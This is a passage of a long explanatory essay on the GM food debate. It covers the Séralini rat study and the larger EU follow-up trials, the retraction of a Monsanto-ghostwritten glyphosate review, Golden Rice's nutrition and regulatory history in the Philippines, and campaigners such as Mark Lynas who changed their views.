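- **Seeds.** The committee wanted companies to offer high-yielding varieties with only the pest-resistance traits that farmers in a given region needed.

The health findings are irrelevant to the market power of seed companies, and the committee noted that policy on GM crops involves legal, economic and cultural questions as well as technical ones.

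In *New Report Downplays Harms of Herbicide-Resistant GE Crops*, written for the Center for Food Safety, the campaigners Freese and Gurian-Sherman welcomed the committee's doubts that GM crops are essential to feeding the world. But they accused the committee of favouring the crops and the herbicides used with them.

### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, published the most famous evidence against the consensus. He also chaired the scientific board of CRIIGEN, a non-governmental organisation that studies genetic engineering, according to *Advocacy Science*, a critical account of his work.

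Séralini's team let journalists see the paper early only if they signed an agreement not to contact third parties before publication. *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole 2012) reported that the researchers defended this unusual condition as a way to prevent leaks. The agreement also meant the first news stories could not include the opinions of independent scientists. Those stories ran alongside photographs of rats with enormous tumours.

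The question behind the study was reasonable. Monsanto had tested its herbicide-tolerant maize NK603 on rats for 90 days. Séralini had re-examined the company's data and thought they showed early signs of liver and kidney damage, so he wanted to test the maize for two years, most of a rat's life.

Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014), in *Republished study*, describe the experiment. They used 200 Sprague-Dawley rats, the same strain as Monsanto, and divided them into ten groups, each with ten males and ten females:

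- One control group ate conventional maize and drank plain water.
- Three groups ate NK603 maize grown without Roundup, as 11%, 22% or 33% of their diet.
- Three groups ate the same proportions of NK603 maize that had grown in a field sprayed with Roundup.
- Three groups ate conventional maize and drank water containing Roundup, at three different concentrations.

The researchers reported that two to three times as many females died in every treated group as in the control group, and that treated females developed large mammary tumours earlier and more often. They also reported more liver and kidney damage in treated males. They blamed both the herbicide and the genetic modification.

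### Why ten rats were too few

Female Sprague-Dawley rats often develop mammary tumours without any treatment. By the end of this experiment, 5 of the 10 control females had them, compared with 9 of the 10 females in each of three treated groups.

That looks like a big difference, but suppose the treatment had no effect, and 14 of the 20 rats in such a comparison would have developed tumours anyway. There are 38,760 ways to choose which 14 of the 20 rats those are. In 2,520 of them exactly 5 are in the control group, and in another 210 only 4 are. The probability that the control group would do this well by luck is therefore

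(2,520 + 210) / 38,760 ≈ 7%.

An equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, so the probability of a gap this large in either direction is about 14%, well above the usual 5% threshold. The table shows the same calculation for all nine treated groups.

| Treated females with mammary tumours | Number of groups | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
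| 6 of 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 65% |
| 8 of 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 9 of 10 | 3 | 14% |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 3% |

Only the group in which every female had tumours passes the usual test for statistical significance. But with nine groups, the chance that at least one would differ this much could be nearly 30%.

All nine treated groups did worse than the controls, but they were all compared with the same ten control rats. If those ten happened to be unusually healthy, every treated group would look worse. Among the treated females, 72 of 90 had mammary tumours. If treatment made no difference, a control group of ten would have five or fewer cases about 5% of the time. This was a good reason to run a larger experiment but poor evidence of harm, especially because the team had examined 34 organs, which made chance findings as likely as in Pusztai's experiment.

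Séralini's case is also weakened because tumours did not increase with the dose. Females that drank the least Roundup had 20 mammary tumours between them, those on the middle dose had 16, and those on the highest dose had 12, even though the highest concentration was 45 million times the lowest. Séralini and colleagues answer that substances that disrupt hormones do not necessarily do more harm at higher doses. That may be true of some chemicals, but it makes their claim of harm very hard to test, because almost any pattern of results would fit.

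In their defence, the researchers point out that they designed the study to test general toxicity, not cancer, and that the international guideline of at least 50 rats of each sex per group is for cancer studies. They took blood from as many rats per group as Monsanto had, and from the same strain, so anyone who accepted Monsanto's blood tests had little reason to reject theirs because of the strain or the number of animals. This argument does not cover the tumours, which made the study famous. The strain develops tumours naturally, but no control rat had one that the researchers could feel in the first 14 months. Natural tumours therefore hardly affect a 90-day study, but they greatly affect a two-year study like this one.

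### The retraction and the republication

The European Food Safety Authority judged the study's design and statistics too poor to use in assessing food safety, Nicole reported. In November 2013 the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology* withdrew the paper. Its editor had examined the raw data and found no evidence of fraud, according to *Elsevier Announces Article Retraction from Journal Food and Chemical Toxicology* (2013). He called the results "inconclusive" because the groups were small and the strain was prone to tumours. The journal's reviewers had raised the issue of group size before publication but decided the paper was still worth publishing.

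Séralini's supporters had some reason to object to the retraction. Journals normally retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and the editor had described these results as "not incorrect". Many other small studies are also inconclusive, and journals don't retract them. Scientific American's *Study Linking Genetically Modified Corn to Rat Tumors Is Retracted* reported allegations of conflicts of interest at the journal. It also quoted Corinne Lepage, a member of the European Parliament who had co-founded CRIIGEN, saying that the paper asked "good questions".

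Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study with the same data in June 2014. An editor said the journal wanted to allow open discussion and was not judging the content. In the new version, Séralini and colleagues themselves called for larger groups to "confirm or refute" the apparent rise in tumours and deaths.

### The larger trials

The EU paid for two sets of follow-up experiments, GRACE and G-TwYST. GRACE tested MON810, the insect-resistant maize that Spanish farmers grow, in groups of 10 to 20 rats of each sex. It found no harmful effects after 90 days (Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues, 2014, *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties*) or after one year (Zeljenková, Aláčová and colleagues, 2016, *One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety*). *Expression profiling of key pathways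 in rat liver*, a separate analysis of the rats' livers, found changes in the activity of some stress-response genes in males, but no consistent effect attributable to the maize. Testbiotech, a German campaign group, criticised how the researchers had presented the 90-day results, and one of the researchers, Steinberg, replied point by point in *Response to a report and press release by Bauer-Panskus and Then* (2014). GRACE could not settle the argument about Séralini's rats because it tested a different maize.

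*Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) reports G-TwYST's two-year trial of NK603 maize in rats, which had 50 rats of each sex per group in its cancer part. The rats were Wistar Han, which develop fewer tumours in most organs than the strain Séralini used. The pathologists counted 22 mammary tumours in the control females, 25 in those on the highest dose of unsprayed GM maize and 19 in those on the highest dose of sprayed GM maize. The control figure, 44 tumours per 100 rats, is not far below the 50% of control females affected in Séralini's study, so group size seems to have mattered more than strain.

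The table gives the number of rats, out of 50, that died before the end.

| Diet | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional maize | 18 | 24 |
| 11% GM maize, unsprayed | 14 | 26 |
| 33% GM maize, unsprayed | 17 | 20 |
| 11% GM maize, sprayed | 18 | 19 |
| 33% GM maize, sprayed | 27 | 17 |

If GM maize doubled or tripled deaths among females, as Séralini's results suggested, this trial would almost certainly have shown it. However, 27 males on the highest dose of sprayed maize died, significantly more than in the control group. Steinberg and colleagues attribute the deaths to weight, because these males had grown heavier than the controls and overfed rats tend to develop fatal pituitary tumours earlier. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the result, so it deserves some caution. But females on the same diet died less often than the controls, and among eight comparisons of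 death rates, chance alone would produce a difference like this about a fifth of the time.

The researchers also described the trial's limits. If 10% of control rats have a disease, groups of 50 can reliably detect an increase only if the rate roughly triples. The trial revealed little about glyphosate, because the sprayed maize contained hardly any and all the diets, including the control diet, had traces from other ingredients. Toxicologists can give rats a pure chemical at many times the human dose, but a rat can eat only so much maize before its diet becomes unbalanced. Steinberg and colleagues therefore concluded that feeding trials add little to a chemical and genetic analysis of the plant unless there is a specific suspicion to test. EU law nevertheless required companies to run a 90-day trial for each new type of GM crop.

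In France, the publicly funded GMO90+ project fed rats NK603 and MON810 for six months. Coumoul and colleagues (2019) reported no biologically meaningful sign of harm.

### The case against a consensus

The best-known statement of dissent is *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (2015), written by the Swiss-based ecologist Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues and signed by about 300 people. It argues that nobody had followed people who eat GM food and compared their health with that of people who don't, and that supporters exaggerate what official bodies have concluded.

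Both points are largely correct. For most of the period American shops did not have to label GM food, so researchers could not easily tell who had eaten it, and comparing whole countries is a poor substitute. The official conclusions are also more cautious than "proven safe". But the lack of long-term human studies reduces certainty but is not evidence of harm, and few conventional foods have been studied that way either. And a consensus does not require unanimity. Three hundred signatures show that some qualified people disagree, which is compatible with Pew's finding that most scientists do not.

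Sheldon Krimsky, who studied science policy at Tufts University, made a stronger case in *An Illusory Consensus behind GMO Health Assessment* (2015). He identified 26 animal feeding studies that reported harm or uncertainty, and found that published reviews disagreed. Krimsky was right that supporters should not pretend these studies don't exist. But counting them gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and any large experiment produces some apparent effects. Steinberg and colleagues, whose trials found no harm, ran 3,472 tests for differences between groups. About 5% of the tests, or up to about 170, gave significant results, as expected from chance.

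Industry funding is a more serious problem. *Strategic science translation in emerging science*, a study of disputes over toxicity research, cites Marek Cuhra's review of feeding studies on glyphosate-tolerant soya. Cuhra found that companies had carried out or paid for most of the studies, and that many used soya that had not been sprayed with glyphosate. Farmers normally spray it, so those studies did not test what people and animals eat. A company can get a reassuring result this way without falsifying anything. But industry money cannot explain the results of GRACE, G-TwYST or GMO90+, which governments funded.

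### The ghostwritten glyphosate paper

Monsanto also interfered with the scientific literature more directly. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which a Monsanto employee suggested that company staff write a new paper and outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

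The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, after it had been cited 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes had asked for the retraction that July, and the editor said theirs was the first complaint he had received. In his retraction notice, quoted in Nestle (2026), he also criticised the authors for basing their conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although they knew of other studies.

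Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the paper's acknowledgements had disclosed the company's involvement and that regulators around the world had independently judged glyphosate safe. The acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions but did not disclose that they had written the text.

The editor took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. IFLScience's *25 year old paper on controversial glyphosate weedkiller retracted* reported that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency was revising its own assessment after losing a court case. One expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* objected to the review's claim that there was no risk, arguing that a risk can be low or negligible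 but never zero.

The retraction is relevant to glyphosate-tolerant crops, but not to Bt crops that farmers don't spray with glyphosate, or to whether inserting a gene makes a plant dangerous to eat. Farmers also use glyphosate on conventional crops, so any danger from residues would come from the weedkiller, not the modification. But this distinction matters little to someone eating sprayed GM soya, and the evidence on residues is weaker than the evidence on the modified plants.

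## Golden Rice, 1999 to 2026

Golden Rice was meant to help the people who eat it, whereas most GM crops were designed to help farmers. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and its inventors hoped it would prevent blindness and death among children who eat little besides rice. In July 2000 *Time* put it on the cover with the claim that it could save a million children a year. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it, but a court stopped them in 2024.

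### How rice came to make beta-carotene

Vitamin A deficiency weakens resistance to infection and can cause blindness. The surface of the eye dries out, and the cornea may then ulcerate. Kettenburg, Hanspach and colleagues (2018), in *From disagreements to dialogue*, cite a World Health Organization estimate that 250,000 to 500,000 deficient children went blind each year between 1995 and 2005, and that half of them died within a year. They warn that most of the data are old, since only 27 countries had reported new estimates since 2006.

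Eggs, milk and liver contain vitamin A itself, while many fruits and vegetables contain beta-carotene. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves, but white rice has none. No known rice variety stores it in the grain, so breeders could not add it by crossing varieties (Van Der Straeten, Bhullar and colleagues, *Multiplying the efficiency and impact of biofortification through metabolic engineering*, 2020).

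Ingo Potrykus in Zürich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg worked on the problem through the 1990s, after the Rockefeller Foundation called for a plant-breeding answer to the deficiency. They had to fill a gap in the grain's chemistry:

1. The grain already makes a molecule called geranylgeranyl diphosphate, which plants use to build many other compounds.
2. An enzyme from a daffodil gene joins two of these molecules into phytoene, which is colourless.
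3. An enzyme from a bacterial gene turns phytoene into lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes.
4. Enzymes that the grain already has turn lycopene into beta-carotene, which makes the rice yellow.

The first version, finished in 1999, contained 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (beta-carotene and related pigments) per gram. In 2005 scientists at the seed company Syngenta replaced the daffodil gene with one from maize, which raised the level to as much as 37 micrograms. Breeders then crossed this rice into varieties popular with Asian farmers, and the resulting lines contained 3.5 to 10.9 micrograms.

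### How much vitamin A is in 100 grams

Much of the dispute turned on whether these amounts were enough to matter. The share of a child's daily need in 100 grams of uncooked rice is

share = (100 × *c* × *r*) / (*k* × *N*),

where *c* is the carotenoid content per gram, *r* the fraction that survives cooking, *k* the number of micrograms of beta-carotene that the body needs to make one microgram of vitamin A, and *N* the daily need. Van Der Straeten and colleagues report that at least 75% survives cooking. The American recommended allowance for a child aged four to eight is 400 micrograms.

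The conversion rate, *k*, is the hardest to estimate. American nutritionists used 12 for a mixed diet of fruit and vegetables. In 2009 Guangwen Tang of Tufts University and colleagues fed Golden Rice to five American adults and found a rate of 3.8. The rate was probably lower because beta-carotene is easier to absorb from rice than from leaves.

The weakest Philippine line has 350 micrograms of carotenoids in 100 grams, of which about 262 survive cooking. The body needs 3.8 micrograms of carotenoids to make one microgram of vitamin A, so it makes 69 micrograms from this amount, or 17% of the child's need. The table gives the same calculation for each version.

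| Rice | Carotenoids per gram | Share of need at a rate of 12 | Share of need at a rate of 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.6 | 3% | 8% |
| Philippine lines, lowest | 3.5 | 5% | 17% |
| Philippine lines, highest | 10.9 | 17% | 54% |
| 2005 version, highest | 37 | 58% | 183% |

Van Der Straeten and colleagues estimate 30% to 40% for 100 grams of the later rice, in the middle of the range for the Philippine lines at the better rate. These figures are slightly high, because not every carotenoid in the rice is beta-carotene. They also assume fresh rice and a meal with some fat, which the body needs to absorb beta-carotene. Filipino opponents cited an Indian study that found rapid losses in storage. If half the beta-carotene were lost before cooking, the Philippine lines would supply 9% to 27% of the child's need at the better rate.

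In 2001 Greenpeace calculated that an adult would have to eat 3.7 kilograms of uncooked Golden Rice a day, or about 9 kilograms cooked, to get enough vitamin A. The calculation is right if an adult needs 500 micrograms and the conversion rate is 12, since 500 × 12 / 1.6 = 3,750 grams. Even at a rate of 3.8, an adult would need 1.2 kilograms uncooked. Greenpeace was therefore largely right about the rice that *Time* had celebrated, although the inventors meant it to supplement people's vitamin A, not supply all of it.

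Some opponents kept making this kind of claim long after the rice had improved. Teodoro Mendoza, an expert witness against Golden Rice, told a Philippine court in 2023 that a person would need to eat 20 kilograms a day. Allowing for losses in cooking, an adult would need about 2.3 kilograms (uncooked) of the weakest Philippine line if the body takes 12 units of beta-carotene to make one unit of vitamin A. If it takes 3.8 units, an adult would need 720 grams of the weakest line or 230 grams of the strongest, and many Asian adults eat more than 230 grams of rice a day.

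### The feeding study in Hunan

Tang and colleagues published a larger test in *The American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* in 2012. They gave 68 children aged six to eight in Hunan, China, Golden Rice, spinach or a capsule of beta-carotene in oil. They had grown the rice and spinach in water containing a heavy form of hydrogen, so they could tell vitamin A made from the test meal apart from the rest in a child's blood. The conversion rate was 2.3 for the rice, 2.0 for the capsule and 7.5 for the spinach. At 2.3, the Philippine lines would supply 29% to 89% of the vitamin A a child needs.

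Greenpeace drew attention to the study that August and accused the researchers of using children as guinea pigs. Chinese investigators found that the parents had not been told the rice was genetically modified, and the authorities dismissed three officials involved. Tufts found no evidence of harm to the children and no problem with the data, but concluded that the researchers had broken rules on research with human subjects. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers could not document proper ethical approval in China or show that all the parents had received the full consent form.

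The retraction gives no reason to think the figure of 2.3 is wrong. But without the study, the direct evidence on conversion comes mainly from five well-fed Americans. Neither experiment tested whether deficient children who ate the rice for months would become healthier, which is what matters most. Greenpeace was right about consent, and parents who later heard about the study had good reason to distrust the next one.

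### The case that Greenpeace and MASIPAG made

MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists that promotes organic farming, led the local opposition with Greenpeace. Both groups argued that vitamin A deficiency is a symptom of poverty. A child who eats almost nothing but rice also lacks iron, zinc and other nutrients, and adding one nutrient to the rice doesn't correct the other deficiencies. Green leaves, squash, sweet potatoes and eggs would help with several deficiencies at once. The groups also worried that governments would treat Golden Rice as a substitute for land reform and better diets.

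In the meantime, they said, vitamin A capsules and fortified foods already worked. There is good evidence for this. In Philippine nutrition surveys, the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, without any Golden Rice. Van Der Straeten and colleagues, who support genetic engineering, cite an estimate that capsules reduce deaths among preschool children by 12% to 24%. They also report that nearly seven million farm households grow orange sweet potatoes conventionally bred to contain more beta-carotene.

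Supporters of Golden Rice answer that these measures miss many people. Somebody has to keep paying for capsules and delivering them, and deliveries fell during the Covid pandemic. *From Golden Rice to Golden Diets* (De Steur, Stein and Demont, 2022) reports that about three billion people cannot afford a healthy diet, and that nearly one in five young children in the rural Philippines was still deficient in vitamin A. It describes the rice as an addition to other programmes, not a cure for malnutrition. Varied diets are a good long-term goal, but that is a weak reason to forbid the rice unless it takes money or attention away from something better, and opponents had little evidence that it did.

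MASIPAG's members had a more direct interest in preventing contamination. Mael Jethel Kapunan, an organic farmer on the island of Mindanao, testified that organic growers would lose their certificates if GM rice got into their crops. Jocelyn Jamandron, an organic farmer from Antique province, added that they would have no crop insurance or liability scheme to cover their losses. The government replied that rice mostly pollinates itself and that farmers would grow Golden Rice in irrigated lowlands, far from the highlands where most traditional varieties grow. That makes crossing less likely, but seeds can also get mixed in mills and sacks. Mendoza pointed to an unapproved GM rice that got into American exports in 2006 and cost its developer, Bayer, $750 million. These losses were commercial and provide little evidence about health, but the farmers who bear them gain nothing from the technology.

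Greenpeace also called Golden Rice a Trojan horse that would make other GM crops acceptable. Syngenta had agreed to free licences for farmers in developing countries who earned less than $10,000 a year, and they could replant their own seed. These terms addressed royalties but not the suspicion that the industry wanted a humanitarian showpiece, and the industry plainly did find Golden Rice useful as one. In the Philippines, however, farmers had already been growing GM maize since 2003.

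Finally, the opponents argued that regulators had not looked hard enough for unintended effects. Charito Medina, another of their witnesses, complained that the developer had answered "not applicable" to 44 of 48 questions on a health form. But regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States all judged the rice safe to eat in 2018. The American regulator noted that the rice contained too little beta-carotene to justify a nutritional claim on the label. Opponents often quote this, but American rules for such claims depend on how much of a food Americans eat, and Americans eat far less rice than Filipinos do.

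Kettenburg and colleagues analysed 64 academic articles on Golden Rice and found that 77% supported it and 14% opposed or doubted it. This support is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about four in ten articles came from people connected with the project or with biotechnology companies, and only four came entirely from authors in developing countries. Plant scientists mostly asked whether the rice would work, while many social scientists asked why people were malnourished.

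### The ruined trial and the Nobel laureates

On 8 August 2013 several hundred protesters broke into a government research station in Pili, in the Bicol region of the Philippines, and uprooted a field trial of Golden Rice. Local activists from the peasant movement KMP were among the leaders. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which was developing the rice with the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), had other trial sites, so the loss set the research back but did not end it. As in Europe, the protesters destroyed an experiment that could have tested some of their claims, including that the rice would disappoint farmers.

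Three years later, the biologist Richard Roberts organised an open letter from Nobel laureates to Greenpeace, the United Nations and governments. It had 107 signatures when he released it at the end of June 2016, and others signed later. The laureates asked Greenpeace to stop campaigning against GM crops, and Golden Rice in particular. They ended by asking how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking Golden Rice and that the rice had so far failed to work.

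The laureates correctly said that scientific bodies had found approved GM foods as safe as others. But few of them had worked on nutrition or rice breeding, and their charge about deaths needed evidence that Greenpeace was keeping a finished product from people. No such product existed in June 2016. PhilRice applied to test its eventual version outdoors in February 2017 and to release it to farmers in October 2020. Greenpeace's reply was also misleading, because the group had campaigned for years to stop the trials that would show whether the rice worked.

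### What the delay cost, and who caused it

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), in which the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because it had not introduced the rice. A lost life-year can be a year lost to early death or a longer period lived with blindness or illness, so the figure is not a count of deaths.

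Wesseler and Zilberman treated approval as a decision that a government can postpone while it waits for more information. In their model, a government should approve the rice once the expected benefits exceed the costs by enough to compensate for losing the option to wait. India had not approved it, so they calculated that the government must have seen the costs as at least $199 million a year, and they took that figure as a measure of the opponents' power.

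The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The rice was ready.** They assumed that India could have introduced it in the early 2000s.
- **People would have eaten it.** The health benefits depend on how many farmers grow the rice and how many deficient families buy it. An earlier study of India by Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006) put the possible gain at anything from 204,000 to 1.38 million life-years annually, depending on such assumptions.
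- **Opposition explains the wait.** They inferred the $199 million from the delay itself, so any other cause of delay would also have counted as opposition.

The first assumption is the weakest. In the early 2000s, 100 grams of the only Golden Rice that existed would have met 3% to 8% of a child's vitamin A need. Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a development researcher, argue in *Disembedding grain* (2017) that the later versions were not ready either, because breeders struggled to match the yields of varieties farmers already grew. IRRI itself reported disappointing yields in 2014.

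Part of the trouble came from where the new genes were inserted. The developers first concentrated on a plant called GR2-R. When Indian researchers crossed it into a popular local variety, the offspring were stunted and pale, and in 2017 the researchers reported that the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene involved in growth. The developers had by then switched to another plant, GR2E, and had to repeat much of the breeding. This counts heavily against Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate, which was for India. Van Der Straeten and colleagues, whose team includes an IRRI scientist, concede that better early selection would arguably have saved time.

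Potrykus has long blamed regulation instead, with some justification. Regulators approve each insertion of genes separately, so developers have to commit early to a single plant, and a bad choice sets them back badly. Van Der Straeten and colleagues also describe activists' attention as one reason for the slow progress. But in Bangladesh, where an application from November 2017 was still under review three years later, they suggest a more mundane reason. Golden Rice gives farmers no extra yield, so agriculture ministries have little reason to take a political risk for it.

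The Philippine dates allow a rough division of the time.

| Period | What held up the rice |
|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | The first version contained too little beta-carotene |
| 2005–February 2017 | Developers selected plants, bred local varieties and started again with GR2E |
| February 2017–July 2021 | Regulators reviewed the applications, and PhilRice ran its field trial |
| July 2021–April 2024 | PhilRice had a permit and began to multiply and distribute seed |
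| From April 2024 | A court order stopped planting |

Regulators took 27 months to allow the field trial, while MASIPAG and Greenpeace lodged objections, but only nine months to approve commercial planting. Opponents clearly caused the delay since 2024. They probably caused a modest part of the earlier delay, both directly and by making regulators cautious, but the table suggests that technical problems caused more of it. The estimate of 1.4 million life-years lost is a useful warning that waiting can do harm, but it would be unfair to hold Greenpeace responsible for the full figure.

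### The first case, over Bt eggplant

The Philippine courts had already dealt with another GM crop, an eggplant that scientists at the University of the Philippines Los Baños had developed. It makes a Bt protein against the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the plant. Danilo Marzan, a farmer, later testified that the pest had destroyed 80% of his family's eggplants and that the insecticides used against it were expensive and also killed useful insects.

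In April 2012 MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the Supreme Court to stop the field trials. They used the writ of *kalikasan* (Filipino for "nature"), a remedy against environmental damage serious enough to affect at least two cities or provinces. The Court of Appeals ordered a halt in May 2013. In December 2015 the Supreme Court upheld that order, struck down the country's rules on GM crops and suspended all new applications until the government wrote better rules.

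Seven months later the Supreme Court reversed itself. It dismissed the campaigners' case because the trials had finished and the permits had expired before the lower court ruled, leaving nothing to stop. It did not decide whether the eggplant was safe. By then the campaigners had obtained much of the reform they wanted, because new government rules brought in the health and environment departments and gave the public more say.

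### The ruling of April 2024

The government approved Golden Rice as food in December 2019 and for commercial planting in July 2021. In October 2022 MASIPAG, Greenpeace and their allies petitioned the Supreme Court again, this time against both the rice and the eggplant. The eggplant received its planting permit the day after they filed. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence.

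On 17 April 2024 three judges of that court ruled for the campaigners. The judgment, written by Ong (2024), relies on a Philippine court rule that requires judges to apply the precautionary principle when there is "a lack of full scientific certainty" about whether an activity causes environmental harm. The judges accepted that a comprehensive literature found GM foods safe, but they concluded from the experts' testimony that "no consensus could be reached on the safety or harmful effects" of the two crops, and that the crops' "overall safety guarantee" was still unknown. They put the burden of proof on the developers, as the strong version of the principle requires.

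The court did not find that Golden Rice was harmful. Its reasoning about consensus is poor, because each side in a lawsuit chooses experts who support it, so the experts will nearly always disagree. Some of the evidence was very weak. One doctor described more skin complaints in villages near Bt maize but admitted not having done a complete study, and Golden Rice contains no Bt protein. An opponent of Bt eggplant reported farmers in Bangladesh had lost money on the crop, then acknowledged under questioning that a government institute there had found a sixfold rise in net returns.

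The judges had better reasons for criticising the regulators. Government rules required agencies to monitor GM crops after approval. Officials testified that they visited fields twice a season to check for insect resistance and effects on other species, but nobody was monitoring the health of people who ate the crops. When asked how a problem would come to light, the officials and the developers mostly pointed to the scientific literature and public complaints. One expert for the developers objected that it makes no sense to monitor a food for a danger that nobody has identified. A witness for the campaigners answered that regulators would not find problems without looking for them. She described how GM maize had crossed with a traditional white maize that people eat in Mindanao and spread without a permit, while officials did nothing.

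The court also struck down the planting permit for Golden Rice on a technicality. The rules required a local elected official on the committee that vetted the field trial in Isabela province. PhilRice added one only after it had received the trial permit. One of the original members was an elected village councillor, but she had signed as president of a rural women's federation, so the court did not count her. It held that the trial permit was invalid, and therefore so was the planting permit that depended on it.

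The court revoked the planting permit for Golden Rice and stopped work on the eggplant until the government submitted proof of safety and legal compliance. It also barred all new applications for GM crops until the agencies showed how they would monitor the crops. An order to start monitoring would have dealt with the regulators' failure. The demand for proof of safety is much harder to meet because the judges had already found the existing safety studies insufficient.

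### The appeal

PAN Asia Pacific, a network that campaigns against pesticides, welcomed the court decision in *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines 'inspiring'* and called for ecological farming instead. The Philippines' national science academy, NAST PHL, said 50 of its members had signed a statement by 30 April 2024 that the decision caused unnecessary delay. PhilRice said the rice could double the vitamin A intake of children in the poorest 40% of the population.

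The Court of Appeals modified its decision in August 2024 but still prohibited commercial planting of Golden Rice. PhilRice then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling and suspend it in the meantime, as Arcalas (2024) reported in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*. The freeze on other GM crops later ended. In April 2026 regulators approved a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial planting, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

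That article describes a two-day event on crop biotechnology that ISAAA and CropLife Philippines, an industry association, held for judges that autumn. Representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals attended. Judges should not learn the science from an industry with an interest in cases like this one, though they may well need to know more about it.

The Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that the US Department of Agriculture described the appeal as still under review on 1 December 2025. The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

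## Campaigners who changed their minds, and Europe's new rules for gene-edited crops

While scientists were still testing Golden Rice in the Philippines, a few European environmentalists announced that they had been wrong about GM crops. The best known is Mark Lynas, a British writer who had spent several years tearing them up. In January 2013 he apologised for this in a speech to the Oxford Farming Conference, reproduced in *Mark Lynas on the benefits of GM* (Lynas, 2013).

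### What changed Lynas's mind

When Lynas first heard about Monsanto's soya in the 1990s, he saw a big American company with a bad record putting something experimental into food without telling anyone. Mixing genes between species seemed unnatural to him, and he expected the new genes to spread like pollution. He was still attacking GM crops in *The Guardian* in 2008, and he doubts he had read any peer-reviewed papers on plant science by then.

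He had read a great deal about the climate, however. He had taught himself to read scientific papers and follow basic statistics to write his first book on global warming, and his second won a Royal Society prize. He spent much of his time telling people who denied climate change to respect peer review and the scientific consensus, and eventually noticed that he was ignoring the same kind of evidence about GM crops. A reader's comment under his last anti-GM article also unsettled him. The reader asked whether, if he opposed the crops because big corporations sold them, he also opposed the wheel because car companies sold it.

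Lynas then read the research and dropped several beliefs:

- **Chemicals.** He had assumed that GM crops increased their use, but insect-resistant cotton and maize needed less insecticide.
- **Profits.** He had thought only big companies gained, but farmers had saved billions of dollars.
- **Seed saving.** He had blamed "Terminator" technology, which would make a crop's seeds sterile, for stopping farmers from saving seed. It never reached the market, and hybrid crops had long given farmers a reason to buy new seed each year.
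- **Demand.** He had believed nobody wanted the crops, but farmers in India and Brazil had planted pirated GM seed.
- **Safety.** He had thought the technique dangerous, but came to see it as safer and more precise than breeding with random mutations.

The point about insecticide agrees with later findings by the US National Academies. But the list leaves out herbicides, where early reductions in use generally did not last. Other parts of the speech were wrong. Lynas said that GM crops were still banned in Africa, India and the rest of Asia, although he also described Indian farmers growing GM cotton. He blamed over-regulation for keeping Golden Rice out of use for a decade, but breeders had not yet produced a version that farmers would want.

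Lynas's best argument is the comparison with climate science. Someone who tells others to trust the scientific consensus on climate needs a good reason to reject the consensus on GM food. But this argument covers only the safety of the food, not questions such as who should own the seed, so Lynas went further than his evidence when he declared "the GM debate is over".

### What his critics said

Lynas claimed to have helped start the anti-GM movement. GMWatch's *A Rebuttal to Mark Lynas's GMO Reversal* calls him only a former critic who had "at least once" helped to rip up a GM crop trial, and complains that journalists love a U-turn. His claim looks somewhat overstated, since Jeremy Rifkin and Benedikt Haerlin had been campaigning for years before he joined in. He may have helped to start the British protests, but the wider movement would have existed without him.

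Other critics thought he had missed the point. Bob Phelps, an Australian campaigner, objected that most of the discussion was "about commercial products, not science" (Phelps (2013), in *The GM dream has not delivered*). The writer Colin Tudge, reporting from a rival conference in Oxford at the same time, headed his reply "GM and the corruption of science" (Tudge (2013), in *The Oxford Real Farming Conference 2013*). Phelps has a point about patents and marketing, but it does not support the claim of campaigners who had told people the food was unsafe.

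Lynas has also faced years of accusations that he is in Monsanto's pocket, according to The Packer's *Ex-GMO Foe Mark Lynas Defends Commercial Agriculture*. He replied that the public was stuck between campaigners' myths and companies' sales pitches.

### Tindale, Moore and WePlanet

Stephen Tindale ran Greenpeace's British branch in the early 2000s and later came out in favour of nuclear power and GM crops. He had held a more senior position than Lynas, so his change of mind is in some ways more telling, though it attracted less attention.

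Patrick Moore, a Canadian, is often listed with them but did not recant in the same sense. He was a prominent early member of Greenpeace who left in 1986, ten years before GM soya reached Europe. He later consulted for industry and led protests against Greenpeace over Golden Rice. Moore also rejects the scientific consensus on climate change, so he cannot make Lynas's argument about consistency.

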